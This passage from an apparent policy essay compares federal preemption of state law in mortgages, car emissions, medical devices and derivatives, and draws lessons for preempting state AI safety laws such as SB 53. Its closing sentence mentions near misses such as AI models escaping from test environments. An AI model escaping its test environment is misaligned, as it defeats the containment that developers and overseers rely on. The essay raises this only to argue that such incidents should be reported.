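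Even lenders still bound by state law changed their behaviour. Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar found in *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (2016) that where national banks had a larger share of the market, their competitors made more use of risky features that state laws did not restrict, such as interest-only payments. Ding and colleagues used independent companies as their benchmark, so they may have underestimated the exemption's effect. Something similar could happen if a state exempted only AI developers that had signed a federal agreement, since the others would be under pressure to do no more than the law required.

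Congress curtailed the preemption rules in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, according to an article abstract posted by Public Citizen. But twenty-two years after the exemption, banks and states are still arguing in court about which state laws apply. Mondaq's *OCC Preemption Decision and Final Rule Regarding Mortgage Escrow Account State Laws* reports that the OCC has started issuing preemption decisions again after more than a decade. One concerns a New York law that makes banks pay interest on money they hold for homeowners' taxes and insurance.

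### Car emissions

In the 1960s carmakers feared having to meet different pollution rules in different states. Congress responded in 1967 by barring states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, except for California, which had begun regulating earlier. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards if they give manufacturers two years' notice, but they must copy the standards exactly, so a carmaker faces at most two sets.

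California needs a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for its standards. The standards must be at least as protective as the federal ones "in the aggregate", so some can be more lenient if others make up for it. The EPA can refuse only on a few grounds, such as finding that California does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions". It has granted more than 100 waivers and refused only one in full, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's September 2026 opinion in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*.

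The federal government largely borrowed its first emission standards from California. The state also required cars to have on-board systems for detecting emissions faults two years before Congress did. By May 2025, 17 other states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. California's air regulator estimated that states following them accounted for about 40% of new registrations of cars and other light vehicles.

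The arrangement began to break down in 2025. The EPA relabelled three waivers as "rules", which let Congress repeal them by a simple majority under the Congressional Review Act, a law for overturning recent agency rules. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the Senate parliamentarian and the Government Accountability Office had both said the act did not apply to waivers. President Trump signed the repeals that June. One of the waivers had let California require electric vehicles to make up 35% of new car sales in 2026, rising to 100% in 2035, according to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025).

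In June 2026 the EPA tried the same approach with four more waivers, the oldest from 2009, and in July it added two more. California sued. On September 2, Judge Beryl Howell ordered the agency to restore the status quo from before its June announcement until she decides the case, according to Inside Climate News' *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California’s Vehicle Pollution Standards*. The order did not revive the three waivers Congress had already repealed. California and other states are challenging those repeals in a separate case. The Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States* lists a July appeals ruling in that case about which trade groups could join it.

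Congress could copy the two-standard approach for AI by letting one state exceed the federal rules and others adopt its law word for word. That would address developers' fear of fifty different laws. It would work less well than it does for cars, because manufacturers can vary a car from state to state more easily than developers can vary a model. The waivers' recent history is also a reason not to make California ask a federal agency for permission. A hostile administration would find it harder to undermine a federal floor that states could exceed without a waiver.

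### Medical devices

The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device introduced in 1970, caused serious infections and several deaths. That year, California began requiring companies to get approval before selling medical devices, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* Congress created a national system in 1976 and barred states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

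For the riskiest new medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines evidence of safety and effectiveness, spending an average of 1,200 hours on each application, according to a brief filed by the U.S. Department of Justice. A manufacturer can use a much lighter process if its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court put the average for that process at 20 hours.

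In *Lohr*, the Court allowed patients to sue over the design of devices cleared by the lighter process. In 2008, *Riegel* concerned a balloon catheter that had burst inside a patient's artery. The FDA had given the catheter full approval, and the Court ruled 8 to 1 that the patient could not use state law to challenge its safety. Gibson Dunn (2008) explains that the Court saw the lighter process as a check on equivalence and full approval as a check on safety. How much state law federal review displaced therefore depended on how thoroughly the government had examined the product.

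By that reasoning, a voluntary CAISI test should displace very little state law, because CAISI doesn't approve models or set requirements for their design. Bullock notes that the broad preemption clause for medical devices comes with an extremely detailed federal regulatory system. Few supporters of AI preemption want anything like FDA approval for models, and Bullock thinks such approval would probably be a bad idea.

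The lighter process also carries a risk, because a new device may qualify by resembling an older one that nobody tested thoroughly. The EU Code of Practice creates a similar risk by exempting models from outside evaluation if they are about as safe as earlier ones. SB 53's equivalence clause avoids this particular risk because it compares rules rather than products.

Even full FDA approval replaced only part of what state law did. FDA reviewers can keep a dangerous catheter off the market, but they do not compensate a patient if they miss a defect. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that Congress was unlikely to have removed "all means of judicial recourse" without comment, according to KFF Health News' *Supreme Court Rules FDA Approval of Certain Medical Devices Protects Manufacturers*. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke federal requirements. The comparison with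 AI has an important limit because *Riegel* was about lawsuits for damages, while the state AI laws mainly require disclosure. The case also provides no evidence on whether devices became safer.

### Derivatives

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress ordered regulators to oversee swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments linked to something like an interest rate. Many of the dealers were foreign banks already regulated at home. To avoid making them follow two full sets of rules, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) adopted a policy in 2013 called substituted compliance, which lets a foreign dealer meet some American requirements by following comparable rules in its home country.

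The CFTC assesses foreign rules one category at a time, such as risk management or record-keeping, rather than accepting or rejecting a country's system as a whole. The rules must be comparable to its own and comprehensive, but they do not have to be identical. In December 2013 the CFTC recognised some of the rules of Australia, Canada, the European Union, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland. A Japanese bank might therefore follow Japanese rules on risk management but American ones on another subject.

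Foreign dealers remain registered with the CFTC, which can still examine them. If a dealer breaks the home-country rule it has chosen to follow, the CFTC can take action against it for breaking the corresponding American rule. SB 53 works much the same way for a developer that opts into a federal reporting standard.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees a smaller group of swaps, including those based on a single company's shares. Before it recognizes a foreign system, it needs an agreement with the foreign regulator on sharing information and cooperating on enforcement. It can later change or withdraw that recognition. California's equivalence clause, unlike New York's, does not guarantee the state any such information. California would also find it harder than the SEC to make a binding agreement with the EU's AI Office, since the Constitution restricts states' agreements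 with foreign governments.

This careful approach is slow. The SEC issued its first recognition order, for Germany, in December 2020, more than ten years after Congress gave it the job. Regulators also need enough staff to understand another country's rules and keep up with changes to them. Derivatives regulation is a good model of how to defer without giving up control, but weaker evidence that deference makes markets safer, because it is hard to know how dealers would have behaved under the American rules alone.

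### What separated the better arrangements from the worse

| | Was the replacement as strong? | Who enforced it? | Who could undo the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | No | An active federal supervisor with weaker rules on loan terms | The OCC or Congress, but not the states |
| Car emissions | California's standards must be at least as protective overall | California and the EPA | The EPA within limits, and Congress |
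| Medical devices with full approval | Strong on safety review, but no substitute for compensation | The FDA | The FDA can withdraw an approval; states cannot restore barred claims |
| Derivatives | Comparable in each category recognised | Home-country and US regulators | The US regulator that granted recognition |

The strength of the replacement rule seems to matter more than the enforcer's reputation. National banks had a serious federal supervisor, but its oversight did not make up for the loss of state restrictions on risky loans. A state that accepted a CAISI agreement in place of its own law would take the same risk.

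The power to undo the arrangement helps only if the right government holds it. An American derivatives regulator can go back to applying its own rules if the foreign ones get weaker. States could not undo the mortgage exemption. With car emissions, the federal government used its power to remove stricter rules. The equivalence clauses in the state AI laws are closest to the derivatives model, whereas a federal ceiling would leave states unable to undo it, as they were with the mortgage exemption.

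The purpose of each change may also matter. Di Maggio and Kermani write that the OCC exempted national banks to increase home ownership by making it easier to lend. The derivatives regulators mainly wanted to avoid duplicating supervision. Deference is probably safer when both governments want roughly the same result, but an administration that asks for a "minimally burdensome" AI standard may not want what California wants.

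### Why AI may be different

AI changes much faster than cars or mortgages. Two years' notice gives a carmaker time to redesign an engine, but AI developers can release several generations of models in that time. If an AI regulator took ten years to recognise another government's rules, as the SEC did, the technology those rules were written for would no longer be in use.

Bullock uses the history of electricity to argue against dividing responsibility too early. Electricity reached American homes in the 1880s, but Congress did not give a federal agency authority over interstate wholesale power until 1935. By then lawmakers had decades of experience with what cities and states could regulate. Since Congress is unlikely to wait that long for AI, Bullock suggests that two years of preemption, limited to narrow categories of state law, might leave enough room to correct mistakes. An expiry date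 alone is a weak safeguard, though, because the mortgage exemption's effects still looked good after two years.

Careful deference should be easier in AI because there are few frontier developers. The CFTC had to consider dealers from many countries, while a state AI office could read every developer's safety framework and discuss it with the company. But with so few developers, a mistake in one exemption could affect a large share of the world's most capable models.

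It would also be much harder to tell whether preemption had worked for AI. Ding and colleagues had data on more than a million loans, almost a quarter of which became seriously delinquent. They could compare states with and without strong laws, and lenders that did and did not have to follow them. An AI developer usually offers the same model everywhere, so there would be no unaffected states to compare. Rather than wait for enough AI catastrophes to calculate how often they happen, researchers would have to rely on near misses, such as models escaping from test environments, which they can count only if companies have to report them.
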